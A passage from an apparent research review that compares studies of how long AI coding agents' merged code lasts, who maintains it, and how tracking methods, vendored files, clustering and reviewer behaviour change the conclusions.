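Of the six characteristics, only the share of merged PRs that nobody had reviewed had a statistically significant effect by itself. Each 10-point increase in this share went with a hazard ratio about 6% higher. At that rate, the ratio would be about 32% higher in a project where 60% of merged PRs were unreviewed than in one where 10% were. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval of about 0.1% to 12% for each 10-point increase. Xia and Miller also chose the six characteristics after exploring the same data, which makes a borderline result more likely to arise by chance.

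The researchers see a broader pattern where agent code receives more maintenance in projects with weak safeguards, and they cite technical debt and limited testing as further evidence. Neither result was significant, and the testing result seems to contradict the pattern. The researchers predicted lower hazard ratios for agent code in projects where tests made up more of the changed files, but their results table shows higher ones.

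Together, the six characteristics explained 6% of the variation between projects (R² = 0.06), so a team can predict very little from its review rate about how its agent code will fare. Review could still have a real effect, even if many other things matter more. Some of the unexplained variation may also be noise in the separate hazard ratios. To find out whether review reduces later work, a project could randomly choose which low-risk agent PRs to review and then follow both groups.

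### Who does the work

Agent code would burden people less if agents maintained it themselves. Three studies give very different impressions of how often this happens:

| Source | What the study counted | Work by people | Work by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawada and colleagues | All later commits to 508 files that agents had created, over at least six months | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 2,070 commits that changed agents' lines, over at least five months | 87.7% | 12.3% |
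| *Who Finishes the Job?* | 263 verified fixes to agent PRs within 30 days | 27.4% | 69.6% by the same agent, 3.0% by other agents or bots |

These results can all be true at once. Suppose some agent code receives 100 later commits. Ten are fixes in the first month, 7 by the agent and 3 by people. Of the other 90, mostly new features, the agent makes 5 and people make 85. People then make 88% of the commits, while the agent makes 70% of the early fixes.

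Rahman and colleagues tested how much the choice of unit and time window matters by recalculating the agents' share of the work in several ways:

| What counts as later work | Agents' share for code from supervised agents | Agents' share for Devin's code |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines, full period | 9.8% | 5.7% |
| Commits, full period | 11.4% | 14.3% |
| Commits within 30 days | 12.3% | 22.5% |
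| Follow-up PRs within 30 days | 13.3% | 25.5% |
| Follow-up PRs within 7 days | 15.6% | 29.9% |

The length of the window matters most for Devin, because Devin returns to its own code after a median of 2.8 days, compared with 42 days for Copilot. The first author read 20 of Devin's changes to its own code and judged that 14 belonged to the original work, such as finishing a feature or doing the next task in a series, compared with 6 of 20 for Copilot. Results from a short window therefore partly reflect how often Devin finishes a job in several steps.

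Even with the same unit and window as *Who Finishes the Job?*, agents did only 13% to 26% of the later work, far less than 70%. Part of the remaining gap could arise because that study counted only direct fixes to the original PR. But agents don't appear to specialise in repairs in the data from Rahman and colleagues. Language models classified about 15% of agents' commits to Devin's code as repairs, compared with about 25% of people's commits. The difference was not significant for the supervised agents' code.

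A more likely explanation is that *Who Finishes the Job?* missed many fixes by people, because its data included only a fraction of human PRs. The human PRs also end on 28 June 2025, while the agent PRs continue until 30 July, so the study could count agents' fixes in July but few, if any, by people. It found 72 fixes by people. If that was a fifth of the real total, people would have made 360 fixes, or 65% of all fixes. The share of human fixes that the study captured is unknown, but the 69.6% figure is weak evidence that agents make most of the fixes.

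The other two studies probably overstate the share of work that people do. Sawada and colleagues identified agents by their account names, so an agent working under a developer's name counted as a person. They left out Codex because they couldn't identify its commits this way. When Rahman and colleagues also counted commits that credited an agent as co-author, people's share fell from 87.7% to 83.7%. Counting unlabelled agent work would reduce it further.

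Agents may also be doing a growing share of the maintenance on agent code. In Xia and Miller's data, which run to May 2026, agents made nearly half of all changes to lines written by agents. That figure counts lines, so a few large rewrites could account for much of it. But the projects they studied had all used agents for several months, and people who rely on an agent to write code may increasingly ask it to maintain the code too.

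None of these shares measures human effort directly. When an agent fixes its own bug, a person may still have noticed the problem, described it and reviewed the result. A commit that took an afternoon also counts the same as one that took a minute.

The raw counts from Sawada and colleagues favor agents more than the percentages do. People made 1,284 later commits to the agent-created files and 1,576 to an equal number of human-created files, so agent-created files needed about 19% fewer commits from people on average. Whether this reduces a project's total work depends on how many more files the project ends up with.

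### Comparing projects before and after adoption

The simplest way to measure the effect on a whole project is to compare it before and after it adopts an agent. Khosravani and Mockus did this for four projects that adopted OpenHands. The projects' combined commits rose from 151 in the six months before adoption to 752 afterwards. The researchers warn against attributing the increase to the agent, since a team might adopt an agent because it is about to start a lot of new work.

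Difference-in-differences addresses part of this problem by adding a comparison group of similar projects that haven't adopted the tool:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose a code scanner's warnings rise from 100 to 150 in the adopting projects and from 100 to 120 in the comparison group. Adoption appears to have added 50 − 20 = 30 warnings. The studies below use logarithms, so they compare ratios instead of differences. By that measure, the adopters have 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 times as many warnings as expected, or 25% more.

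The method assumes that, without the tool, both groups would have changed in the same way. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups followed similar trends before adoption. Because projects adopt tools in different months, the studies fit a model to all the months without the tool, use it to predict each adopter's later months without the tool, and average the differences between the predicted and actual results.

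*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 806 projects that added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Cursor introduced its agent in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025, so the results partly reflect an earlier version of the tool.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used the same approach for agents such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code, and counted a project as an adopter from its first agent PR. They separated 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI code editor from 117 that had already used one. The table shows the average changes after adoption, with "n.s." marking those that were not statistically significant:

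| Outcome | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% (n.s.) | +36.3% | +3.1% (n.s.) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3% (n.s.) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0% (n.s.) |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |

Static analysis examines code without running it, and cognitive complexity is a score for how hard the code is to follow. Both measures are totals for the whole project, so they tend to rise as it grows.

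The gain in speed from Cursor was significant only in the first two months, while the increases in warnings and complexity lasted. According to estimates by He and colleagues, higher complexity slows later work, but it would have to increase about threefold to cancel the extra speed, far more than the 42% they measured. They therefore suspect that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

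The extra warnings seem to come mainly from the extra code. In a second model that accounted for the project's size and recent history, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. This second model is more relevant to whether an agent writes worse code than a person. The total matters more to a maintainer, because someone has to deal with 30% more warnings whatever their cause.

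The results for agents are less certain than they look in the table. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that warnings and complexity rise whether or not a project had used an AI editor first, but in projects that had, the increase in warnings could be due to chance. Complexity in those projects was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent PR, so some of the 42.9% increase probably reflects a trend that began before the agent arrived. The AI editor may have contributed to that trend.

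Neither study counted repairs or hours of work. Warnings and complexity suggest that maintenance will be harder, but a project can ignore thousands of minor warnings without any user noticing. He et al. also point out that researchers designed complexity scores for human-written code, and it is unclear whether the scores suit AI-written code.

### Can written instructions reduce the cost?

Some of these averages may hide large differences between teams. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same adopters by whether their repositories contained instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards or rules of behaviour. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53% without these instructions and 27% with them. Warnings rose by 24% and 14%, respectively. Commits increased in both groups.

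There is only weak evidence that a few pages of instructions can halve the added complexity. The projects with instructions were more popular, with a median of 174 stars compared with 55 for those without, and may have had more careful maintainers. The researchers checked for instruction files in November 2025, so some teams may have written them long after adopting an agent. The gap between 53% and 27% could also be due to chance. The two estimates differ by 0.19 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard error of about 0.14 if we treat them as independent, so the difference is not statistically significant. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

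### How many of the problems remain?

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code before and after each of 302,579 commits by Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Of the 484,366 issues the scanners found, 89.3% were code smells, which are signs of poor maintainability such as unused variables. Another 6.0% were likely errors, and 4.7% were security issues. These issues add less maintenance work if developers fix them quickly.

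Liu and colleagues then checked which issues were still in the latest version of each project. They could follow 464,900 of them, and 22.7% remained:

| Age of the issue | Issues tracked | Share still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of issues that remain is about the same for those under three months old and those over nine months old. If developers removed issues at a steady rate, fewer of the older ones would remain. The similar shares suggest that most issues either disappear early or stay for a long time, although the age groups also come from different commits, projects and versions of the tools. Some serious errors lasted for weeks. In the web-scraping project Firecrawl, Devin wrote a function that used a variable called `cache` without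 defining it. The function would crash whenever someone ran that code, and a maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

The overall figure of 22.7% may depend heavily on a few large commits. Liu and colleagues checked 99 issues by hand, and their reported accuracy figures imply that 48 were still present. That is about twice the share in the full data, too large a difference to be chance. The gap could exist because a few commits introduced thousands of issues that later disappeared together, for instance when somebody deleted a directory. In that case, more than 22.7% of the issues from a typical agent commit could persist.

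Agents also remove existing issues. In the same commits, they removed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of about 7,000. They introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. The counting rules favour the agents slightly, because a new issue counted only if it was on a line the commit changed, while any old issue that disappeared from the file counted as fixed.

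This near balance for code smells is hard to reconcile with the 18% to 30% increases in warnings after adoption. The studies used different scanners and projects, and Liu and colleagues left out test files. The adoption studies also include warnings in code that people wrote after adopting the tool, whereas Liu and colleagues scanned only commits that carried an AI tool's name. Liu and colleagues didn't track issues in human commits, so we don't know whether issues introduced by agents last longer than those introduced by people. To find out, a researcher could run the same scanners on both kinds of commit in the same projects and compare how long the issues survive.

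## Why do studies of the same kind of code reach opposite answers?

The studies that disagree about how long agent code lasts used different projects and different methods, so comparing them can't show which of the two caused the disagreement. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman and colleagues varied only the methods. They used the same 2,802 merged PRs as in their earlier survival study and tested nine choices that other researchers had made differently, such as how to follow a line through later commits and how to calculate the uncertainty of the result.

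### What a specification curve shows

When a study involves several defensible choices, a researcher can report the combination that gives the most interesting result, perhaps without meaning to. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed running every reasonable combination, or specification, and plotting all the estimates from smallest to largest. Marks below the curve show which choices produced each estimate.

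"Specification Curve Analysis" uses as an example a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. It identifies 1,728 reasonable ways to test the claim, of which only 37 gave a statistically significant result. To find out whether chance alone could produce 37, it shuffles the names among the hurricanes 500 times and reruns every analysis after each shuffle. Shuffling removes any real link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. In 425 of the 500 shuffles, at least 37 analyses were significant, so the real data supported the claim no more than chance would.

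Most robustness checks change only one analytical choice at a time, which can make a result look more robust than it is. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) tested 267 claims from finance papers. On average, 36% of the analyses that changed one choice supported the claim, compared with 30% of all analyses.

Rahman and colleagues tested nine choices. Five form their specification curve: how to track lines, which files to include, what to count as one unit, which edits count as modifications, and whether to compare code within or across repositories. They ran all 44 workable combinations of these choices for Devin and again for the supervised agents (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code), for a total of 88 analyses. They then repeated the curve while varying two more choices, the standard errors and the follow-up period. The last two, how to classify the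 purpose of a later commit and how to identify who made it, don't affect survival.

The verdict on agent code in each analysis is "retained longer" if the whole 95% interval for the hazard ratio (HR) is below 1, "modified sooner" if the whole interval is above 1, and "no difference" otherwise.

### Lines that only moved

The simplest way to track a line is to note its line number at the merge and later run `git blame` on that number. But if somebody adds a copyright notice at the top of the bookshop's checkout file, all 100 discount lines move down, and a line-number tracker could record them as modified although nobody touched them. Identity tracking instead follows each line through moves and renames, then checks the diff to confirm that a commit changed it.

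Rahman and colleagues ran both trackers on the same 276,314 lines:

| Group | Modified, by line number | Modified, by identity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | 46.8% | 18.3% |
| Devin | 63.8% | 34.9% |
| People | 64.5% | 29.0% |

To see which tracker was right, the first author traced 299 lines by hand. After the sample was weighted to represent the other lines, only 35.9% of the modifications reported by the line-number tracker were real, compared with 98.7% of those reported by identity tracking. Identity tracking missed about 7% of the real modifications. The check left out files with long or complicated histories, where both trackers may do worse.

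Many of the false modifications came from files that seemed to have disappeared. The line-number tracker recorded 70,254 lines as deleted along with their files. For nearly half of those lines, somebody had renamed or moved the file, or the file was missing only because the tracker had received an incomplete list.

Line-number tracking added more false modifications to human code than to Devin's, which distorted the comparison between them. The errors lowered Devin's hazard ratio from 1.29 to 0.99, though neither figure differs significantly from 1. Xia and Miller avoid the simplest form of this error by updating each line's position whenever a later diff shifts the code around it.

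### Files that projects replace in bulk

Including or excluding vendored code (copied third-party code) had a much larger effect than the tracker. Rahman and colleagues found 205,180 lines in the folders and files that usually hold vendored or generated code. Human PRs had added 96% of those lines, mostly in one bundled file.

Developers had modified 46.5% of human lines with these vendored lines included and 25.0% without them. Removing them raised the hazard ratios for the supervised agents and Devin from 0.38 and 0.39 to 0.89 and 0.90. A researcher who left vendored code in could therefore report that people's code was changing more than twice as fast as agents' code, mainly because one project had rebuilt a file. Comparing code within repositories reduces this distortion, because the bundled file then affects the comparison in only one project. With that method, the ratios were 0.78 and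 0.72 with vendored code included.

Studies must also choose whether to count trivial edits. Of the changes to a line's content, 18.8% altered only the spacing, so Rahman and colleagues tried a stricter definition that counts an edit only if it changes the structure of the surrounding function or class. Renaming a variable or changing a discount from 10% to 20% doesn't count, but adding a condition does. The stricter definition matters most for Devin, because developers often restyle its code. In the PHP restyling commit mentioned earlier, only 17 of the 128 edits to Devin's lines counted as structural.

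The two definitions led to the same conclusion in 19 of the 24 pairs of analyses that could be compared, and never to opposite conclusions. For the supervised agents, though, the stricter definition lowered the within-repository hazard ratio from 0.81 (not statistically significant) to 0.72 (significant).

### One pull request with 36,537 lines

The enormous PDFME PR mentioned earlier added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin lines in this analysis, and developers had modified few of them by the end of 2025. Devin's result therefore depends on how much weight the PR receives. These are the estimates across repositories:

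| What counts once | HR for Devin (95% interval) | HR for supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each line | 0.90 (0.43 to 1.89) | 0.89 |
| Each PR | 1.19 (0.91 to 1.55) | 0.72 |
| Each block of consecutive new lines | 1.56 (1.07 to 2.28) | 0.83 |

Rahman and colleagues point out that each row is useful for a different question. Counting lines is the better way to estimate how much of an agent's total output will last. The second row is more useful to a maintainer deciding whether to accept the next PR, because that PR probably won't have 36,537 lines.

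The third row needs more care because a block counts as modified as soon as anyone changes one of its lines, which makes larger blocks more likely to count, and 18% of Devin's blocks have more than ten lines, compared with 11% of people's. But size doesn't explain the whole result. Among blocks of similar size, Devin's HR was 1.39 for single lines (not significant), 1.74 for blocks of two to ten lines and 1.44 for larger ones.

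Sampling can unintentionally change the weights. A researcher might follow at most 20 files per PR and 100 lines per file to save computing time. This limit removed 57.1% of Devin's lines, mostly from its largest PRs, and raised its line-level HR from 0.90 to 1.29.

The supervised agents' lines are less concentrated, so their combined HR stayed below 1 whichever unit the researchers counted. Estimates for individual agents can still vary widely. Cursor's within-repository HR was 1.81 in the earlier study and 0.38 (0.15 to 3.70) in the later one, which counted each line once and used a different tracker.

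### Longer follow-up, fewer pull requests

Requiring longer follow-up leaves less code to study, because these data end on 31 December 2025. A researcher who wants at least eight months of follow-up has to drop every PR merged after April. That removes 142 of Devin's 412 PRs, including the one in PDFME, and 61.7% of Devin's lines.

With the remaining PRs, Devin's line-level HR across repositories rose from 0.90 to 1.70. Rahman and colleagues tested whether this was because Devin's code starts to fail after five months. They kept the same smaller set of PRs but ended follow-up at 150 days, and the HR was 1.72, so the extra months made almost no difference. Dropping only the PDFME PR gave an HR of 1.42, so that one PR accounts for much of the change.

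Choosing which period to analyze after seeing the results is also risky. In the first week after the merge, developers appeared to modify Devin's lines 72% faster than human-written lines in the same repositories (p = 0.007). The researchers had picked that week after seeing the survival curves, so they randomly split the repositories in half, chose the early period using one half, and tested it on the other. They did this five times, and the effect never reappeared. Each half had only about 15 repositories, so the test could easily have missed a real effect, but the original finding is still unreliable.

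### Why 10,000 lines can be worth 165

Agent code does much better than human code in some projects and much worse in others. In the repository `wandb/weave`, developers modified 17.2% of the supervised agents' lines and 93.2% of human lines. In `lyqht/mini-qr`, the figures were 73.3% and 1.3%. Lines from the same project, like lines from the same PR, often have the same outcome, so a second line from one project adds much less information than a line from a new project.

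Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect. If every project has m lines, and the correlation between lines in the same project is ρ:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose a study follows 10,000 lines, 200 from each of 50 projects, with a correlation of 0.3 between lines in the same project. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.3, or 60.7, so the sample is equivalent to about 165 independent lines. The correct standard error is therefore nearly eight times (the square root of 60.7) as large as one that treats every line as independent.

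Collecting more lines from the same projects hardly helps. With ten times as many lines from the same 50 projects, the study would have the equivalent of about 166 independent lines instead of 165. Doubling the number of projects, with 200 lines in each, would give it the equivalent of about 330.

The loss was even greater in the real data. When Rahman and colleagues treated lines as independent, the confidence interval for Devin's line-level hazard ratio of 0.90 ran from 0.88 to 0.91, which looks like firm evidence that its code lasts longer. Clustering the standard errors by repository, which accounts for correlation among lines in the same repository, widened the interval to 0.43–1.89. Based on the design effect, the roughly 466,000 lines in that comparison carried about as much information as 200 independent ones.

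The choice of standard error changed more of Devin's verdicts than any other choice. These are the results of the 22 analyses that compared Devin with people across repositories:

| How the standard errors treat lines | Retained longer | No difference | Modified sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines are independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Lines in the same PR are related | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Lines in the same repository are related | 1 | 18 | 3 |

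Within repositories, treating lines as independent led to 11 verdicts that an agent's code was retained longer and 7 that the same agent's code was modified sooner. Clustering the lines by repository changed all 22 verdicts to "no difference".

The researchers got a similar answer when they shuffled the labels on the PRs. When they clustered by repository, 35% of the shuffles produced at least three "modified sooner" verdicts. When they treated lines as independent, about 9% of the shuffles matched the 15 verdicts from the first row, so even that result was not very unusual.

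The shuffling test is imperfect here because nobody assigned Devin to projects at random. Simonsohn and colleagues recommend the test for data with random assignment and suggest bootstrapping for other data. For comparisons across repositories, Rahman and colleagues shuffled the labels among all PRs, which scatters "Devin" PRs over the whole sample, although the real ones come from only 31 repositories. The shuffled results therefore probably vary too little, which makes real differences look more unusual than they are. This makes the test too easy to pass, so Devin's failure to pass it is still informative. It also weakens one result against Devin. With eight months of follow-up, 8 of the 22 analyses found that Devin's code was modified sooner, and only 4.6% of shuffles matched that.

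### What held, and what was too small to see

For the supervised agents, 24 of the 44 analyses found that their code lasted longer than human code, 19 found no difference, and one found that developers modified it sooner. The exception counted blocks and used line-number tracking, the method whose reported modifications were mostly false. The hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of the 44, meaning that the estimated rate of modification was lower for the agents' code.

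Counting verdicts can mislead, because it gives good and bad analyses the same weight. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which 99 unsuitable analyses find nothing and one sound analysis finds a real effect, which a test based on the whole curve would miss. *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being* (2022) also argues that such tests can lead to invalid conclusions. Some of the 88 analyses here are clearly worse than others, because they include vendored code or rely on line numbers. But leaving out those with vendored code doesn't change the pattern. The supervised agents then have 15 verdicts of "retained longer", 12 of "no difference" and 1 of "modified sooner".

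The result also passed the more suitable shuffling test, which swaps labels only among PRs from the same repository. Fewer than 1% of those shuffles produced as many "retained longer" verdicts as the real data, so we can be fairly confident that developers did not modify the supervised agents' code sooner in these projects.

The claim that this code lasts longer needs more caution because it depends mainly on Copilot, the only agent whose own within-repository interval excluded 1 (HR 0.65, from 0.46 to 0.95). The 88 analyses also leave out the earlier study's comparison of code from the same repository and month, in which the advantage almost disappeared.

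For Devin, the main problem is a lack of data. Rahman and colleagues calculated the smallest difference that their within-repository comparison would detect 80% of the time. With the same two constants as in the sample-size formula for reverts, the limits are:

detectable HR = e^(±(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error)

Devin's standard error was about 0.41 on the logarithmic scale, so the comparison could reliably detect a difference only if developers modified Devin's lines at less than 0.32 times or more than 3.13 times the rate of human lines. If the true rate were 50% higher, the comparison would probably not detect it. The limits for the supervised agents were narrower, at 0.63 and 1.58, because 128 repositories had both their code and human code, compared with 31 for Devin.

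A longer study period would not fix this, because Devin opened PRs in only 6 of the 215 repositories from January to June 2026, and 724 of its 780 PRs went to one of them. A better test would need other projects that use both Devin and human programmers.

### Five published designs on the same data

Rahman and colleagues also applied the methods of five earlier studies to their own data, as closely as they could, and then changed one choice in each:

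| Study | Original result | Same method on the new data | After changing one choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | No significant difference overall (HR 1.11), but more repairs to agent code | No significant difference overall (HR 0.92) | The direction of the repair result depends on the classifier |
| Sawada and colleagues | People do about 83% of the maintenance on agent-created files | People do 88% | The share varies, but people still do most of the work |
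| Popescu and colleagues | Human code survives better than every agent's | Human code survives better than code from Cursor, Claude Code and Devin, but not Codex or Copilot | Within repositories, only Copilot differs, and its code lasts longer |
| Kraishan | Claude Code has the lowest churn, and Copilot's is also below people's | Codex and Copilot have slightly lower churn than people | With an adjustment for repository, no agent differs |
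| *Who Finishes the Job?* | Agent PRs have 1.62 times the odds of a verified fix | Agent PRs have 0.86 times the odds of any modification, not significant | Not comparable, because the outcome is different |

The table supports a weaker claim than Rahman and colleagues' conclusion that a single design choice changes each study's headline result. Xia and Miller's overall result held up, as did Sawada and colleagues' finding that people do most of the maintenance. Rahman and colleagues couldn't test the main result of *Who Finishes the Job?* because the data had no verified fixes. The clearest changes are in the other two studies, where most differences between agents and people disappeared once the comparison accounted for the project. Some may have disappeared because comparisons within projects have less data.

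The table also suggests that measurement doesn't fully explain the disagreement. After three weeks, 96.1% of Copilot's lines and 93.2% of Codex's were unmodified, compared with 91.7% of people's. Popescu and colleagues had found the opposite for both agents with a similar method, but they studied different projects and started measuring before the merge. The re-run can't separate the effects of these two differences.

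### A checklist for future studies

Rahman and colleagues end with ten recommendations. Three concern classifying later commits, identifying who made them, and checking whether the hazard ratio changes over time. The other seven appear below, beside what the five earlier studies did:

| Choice | Recommendation | What the five studies did |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Follow lines through moves and renames, and repeat the analysis with a second tracker | Xia and Miller and Popescu and colleagues tracked lines; the others tracked files |
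| Files and weighting | Remove vendored and generated files, keep every remaining line, and report results per line and per PR | Each used one unit: lines, commits, files or PRs |
| Modifications | Report the types of edit, and repeat the analysis counting only structural changes | Four counted any edit; *Who Finishes the Job?* counted verified fixes |
| Comparison | Compare within repositories, and report how many have both kinds of code and how small a difference the study could detect | Xia and Miller and *Who Finishes the Job?* compared within repositories |
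| Standard errors | Cluster by repository | Only Xia and Miller report doing this |
| Follow-up | State the period and which PRs it excludes, and try a longer one | Periods ranged from three weeks to about a year |
| Reporting | Publish a specification curve | None did |

The size of each effect in this section comes from one dataset, and one large PR strongly affects Devin's figures. Without such a PR, the choice between lines and PRs might matter much less. Clustering would still matter wherever thousands of lines come from a few dozen projects. Xia and Miller's study comes closest of the five to meeting the checklist, which is a good reason to give it more weight when the studies disagree.

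## Can agents and people be compared fairly when they do different work?

A study can track every line of code correctly and still mislead if agents and people do different jobs, face different reviewers or work in different projects. Careful measurement can't remove these differences, because they arise before anyone merges the code. To account for them, researchers have to choose a better comparison group or control who does which task.

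### Developers choose what to delegate

In dotnet/runtime, Copilot's agent opens a PR only when a maintainer asks for one. Microsoft calls the agent and human PRs there "fundamentally different populations", because people keep the complex work that needs judgement and give Copilot narrower tasks. Tests made up 65.7% of the lines that Copilot's merged PRs added, compared with 49.9% in a random sample of 500 merged human PRs. Production code made up 29.6% of the added lines in Copilot's PRs and 38.5% in the human sample.

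This mix would make Copilot look better than people even if it wrote every kind of code exactly as well as they do. Suppose 4% of production lines and 1% of test lines need repair, whoever wrote them, and no other lines do. Copilot's overall repair rate would be 1.84% and people's would be 2.04%, a 10% relative difference that comes entirely from the mix. Faults in tests can also go unnoticed. Microsoft warns that Copilot sometimes writes tests that treat an existing bug as correct behaviour, so when a developer later fixes the bug, the test fails as if the fix had broken something.

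The bias can grow as a team gains experience. Excluding PRs that were still open, maintainers merged 84.7% of Copilot's PRs for removing old code but only 54.5% of those for improving performance. They also became cautious about giving it low-level C++ work. If a team learns to give an agent the tasks it does well, the agent's record will improve even if the agent stays the same.

Selection can also work against agents. About 20% of the issues linked to Copilot's PRs were more than two years old, so people had repeatedly passed them over. Developers may also delegate work on code they don't know well, where they are less likely to notice a mistake. The post's author did this with a bug in a text-matching engine and reviewed Copilot's one-line fix in five minutes.

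The same pattern appears outside Microsoft. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 567 Claude Code PRs from early 2025 with 567 human PRs by the same developers in the same projects. Among the merged PRs they classified by hand, 18.8% of the agent PRs involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the human PRs, and 24.9% involved refactoring, compared with 14.9%. About 31% of each group were bug fixes, but the classification doesn't measure difficulty, so the developers may have kept the harder bugs for themselves.

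### Reviewers treat agents and people differently

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared reviews of agent and human PRs in the same popular projects:

| Who reviewed the PR | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI tools | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only people | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of agent PRs and a similar share of human PRs. About 26% of their comments on agent PRs were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human PRs. Counting human comments would therefore overstate how much independent checking the agents' code received.

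Some agent PRs get less attention than human ones, while others get more. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) found that 9.6% of agent PRs were merged within two minutes of opening with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human PRs in the same projects. In dotnet/runtime, however, merged Copilot PRs received a median of 10 comments, while merged human PRs received 7. People also added commits to 52% of Copilot's merged PRs, whereas 10% of merged human PRs included commits by someone other than the author. So people corrected some of the Copilot code that lasts in that project.

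Light review lets more defects into the project than heavy review does. Without knowing how closely reviewers checked the work of agents and of people, we can't tell how much of a difference in later repairs comes from the authors and how much from the reviewers.

### How review can reverse a comparison

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Agents and people each submit 100 changes to a project, and reviewers check the agents' changes much more strictly. The example assumes that reviewers accept every change without a defect.

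| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 100 |
| Defective changes submitted | 40 | 10 |
| Defective changes that reviewers stop | 38 | 6 |
| Defective changes merged | 2 | 4 |
| All changes merged | 62 | 94 |
| Share of merged changes that are defective | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Agents' submissions were four times as likely as people's to be defective (40% versus 10%), but merged agent code has the lower defect rate (3.2% versus 4.3%). Both comparisons are correct. The submission rates show who writes better code before review, which matters to a team deciding how much checking an agent needs. The project's users are affected by the merged rates, which show how reliable the accepted code is under the current review process.

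Using the second pair of figures to answer the first question is dangerous. A manager who saw only the defect rates for merged changes might decide that agents no longer need strict review. If reviewers then caught 60% of the agents' defective changes, the same share as for people, 16 of the 76 agent changes they merged would be defective, and the agents' rate would rise from 3.2% to 21%.

Revert rates, survival curves and repair rates all describe merged code, so they address the second question. Merge rates may add the missing information about submissions, and they are generally lower for agents. In dotnet/runtime, maintainers merged 67.9% of Copilot's PRs and 84.9% of people's, again excluding open ones. Watanabe and colleagues report 83.8% for agents and 91.0% for people, and Pham and Ghaleb report 76.8% and 82.8% for AIDev.

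A rejected PR isn't necessarily defective. One Copilot PR made the parser for text-matching patterns stricter, as an issue had asked. When the maintainer saw which tests Copilot had to change, he realised that the old behaviour was intentional and closed both the PR and the issue. Barrak and colleagues found no stated reason for closure in 75% of the unmerged PRs from disclosed agents. They also estimated that about 29% of unmerged human PRs were never meant to be merged.

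*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 PRs and found that the submitter's characteristics were the dominant influence on whether maintainers merged a PR, for agents and humans alike. A merge rate therefore partly measures how much a project trusts the person or agent that opened the PR.

Running the code shows more directly what review lets through. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran fixes from agent PRs meant to make software faster. The claimed improvement held in 6 of 23 rejected fixes whose PRs reported a measurement. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 met the study's criterion for delivering what they claimed, 3 fell short, and 9 produced no significant gain or made things worse. Maintainers may therefore have filtered out some weak fixes, but they let others through and rejected some that worked. The two groups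 aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers chose rejected fixes that reported a measurement but merged fixes that changed a test. They also had no human fixes to rerun, so the results don't show whether reviewers filter agents' work more effectively than people's.

### Projects affect agents and people differently

Russo measured how much the time taken to merge or close a PR depends on the project. For agent PRs, differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in this time, even after controlling for the PR's size and type, the agent, and project features such as popularity and language.

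Waiting times also vary between projects for human PRs, but less than for agent PRs. In 280 projects with both kinds of PR, the variance between projects was 1.76 times as large for agent PRs as for human ones (95% interval 1.41 to 2.18). For waits of several hours, the typical agent PR in a project one standard deviation slower than average waited about 2.8 times as long as in an average project, and the typical human PR about 2.2 times as long. Rejection rates also varied more between projects for agent PRs.

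Comparing agents and people within the same repository has limits. If slow maintainers delay agents more than people, the gap in waiting times will vary by project, and the average may describe few projects. Xia and Miller found a similar spread in how soon developers modified agent code. Waiting times and rejections are also only indirect evidence about reliability.

Some of the extra variation probably comes from how developers use agents rather than how projects treat them. Russo found a similar pattern in PR size, which the PR's author sets before any review.

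The project matters even more when researchers compare agents with one another. In 285 of the 392 projects in Russo's main model, only one of the five agents had opened PRs, so a ranking of agents that combines all these projects partly reflects differences between the projects.

### The agent changes during the study

Copilot's merge rate in dotnet/runtime rose from 41.7% in May 2025 to around 70% from November onwards. At first, Copilot couldn't download the packages needed to build the project, so it submitted code it couldn't compile. Maintainers merged 38.1% of its PRs from before they began fixing the setup and 69% of those from afterwards. Microsoft credits better preparation rather than better models. That is probably right for the first jump, but the 69% covers ten months in which the models also improved and maintainers learned which tasks to assign.

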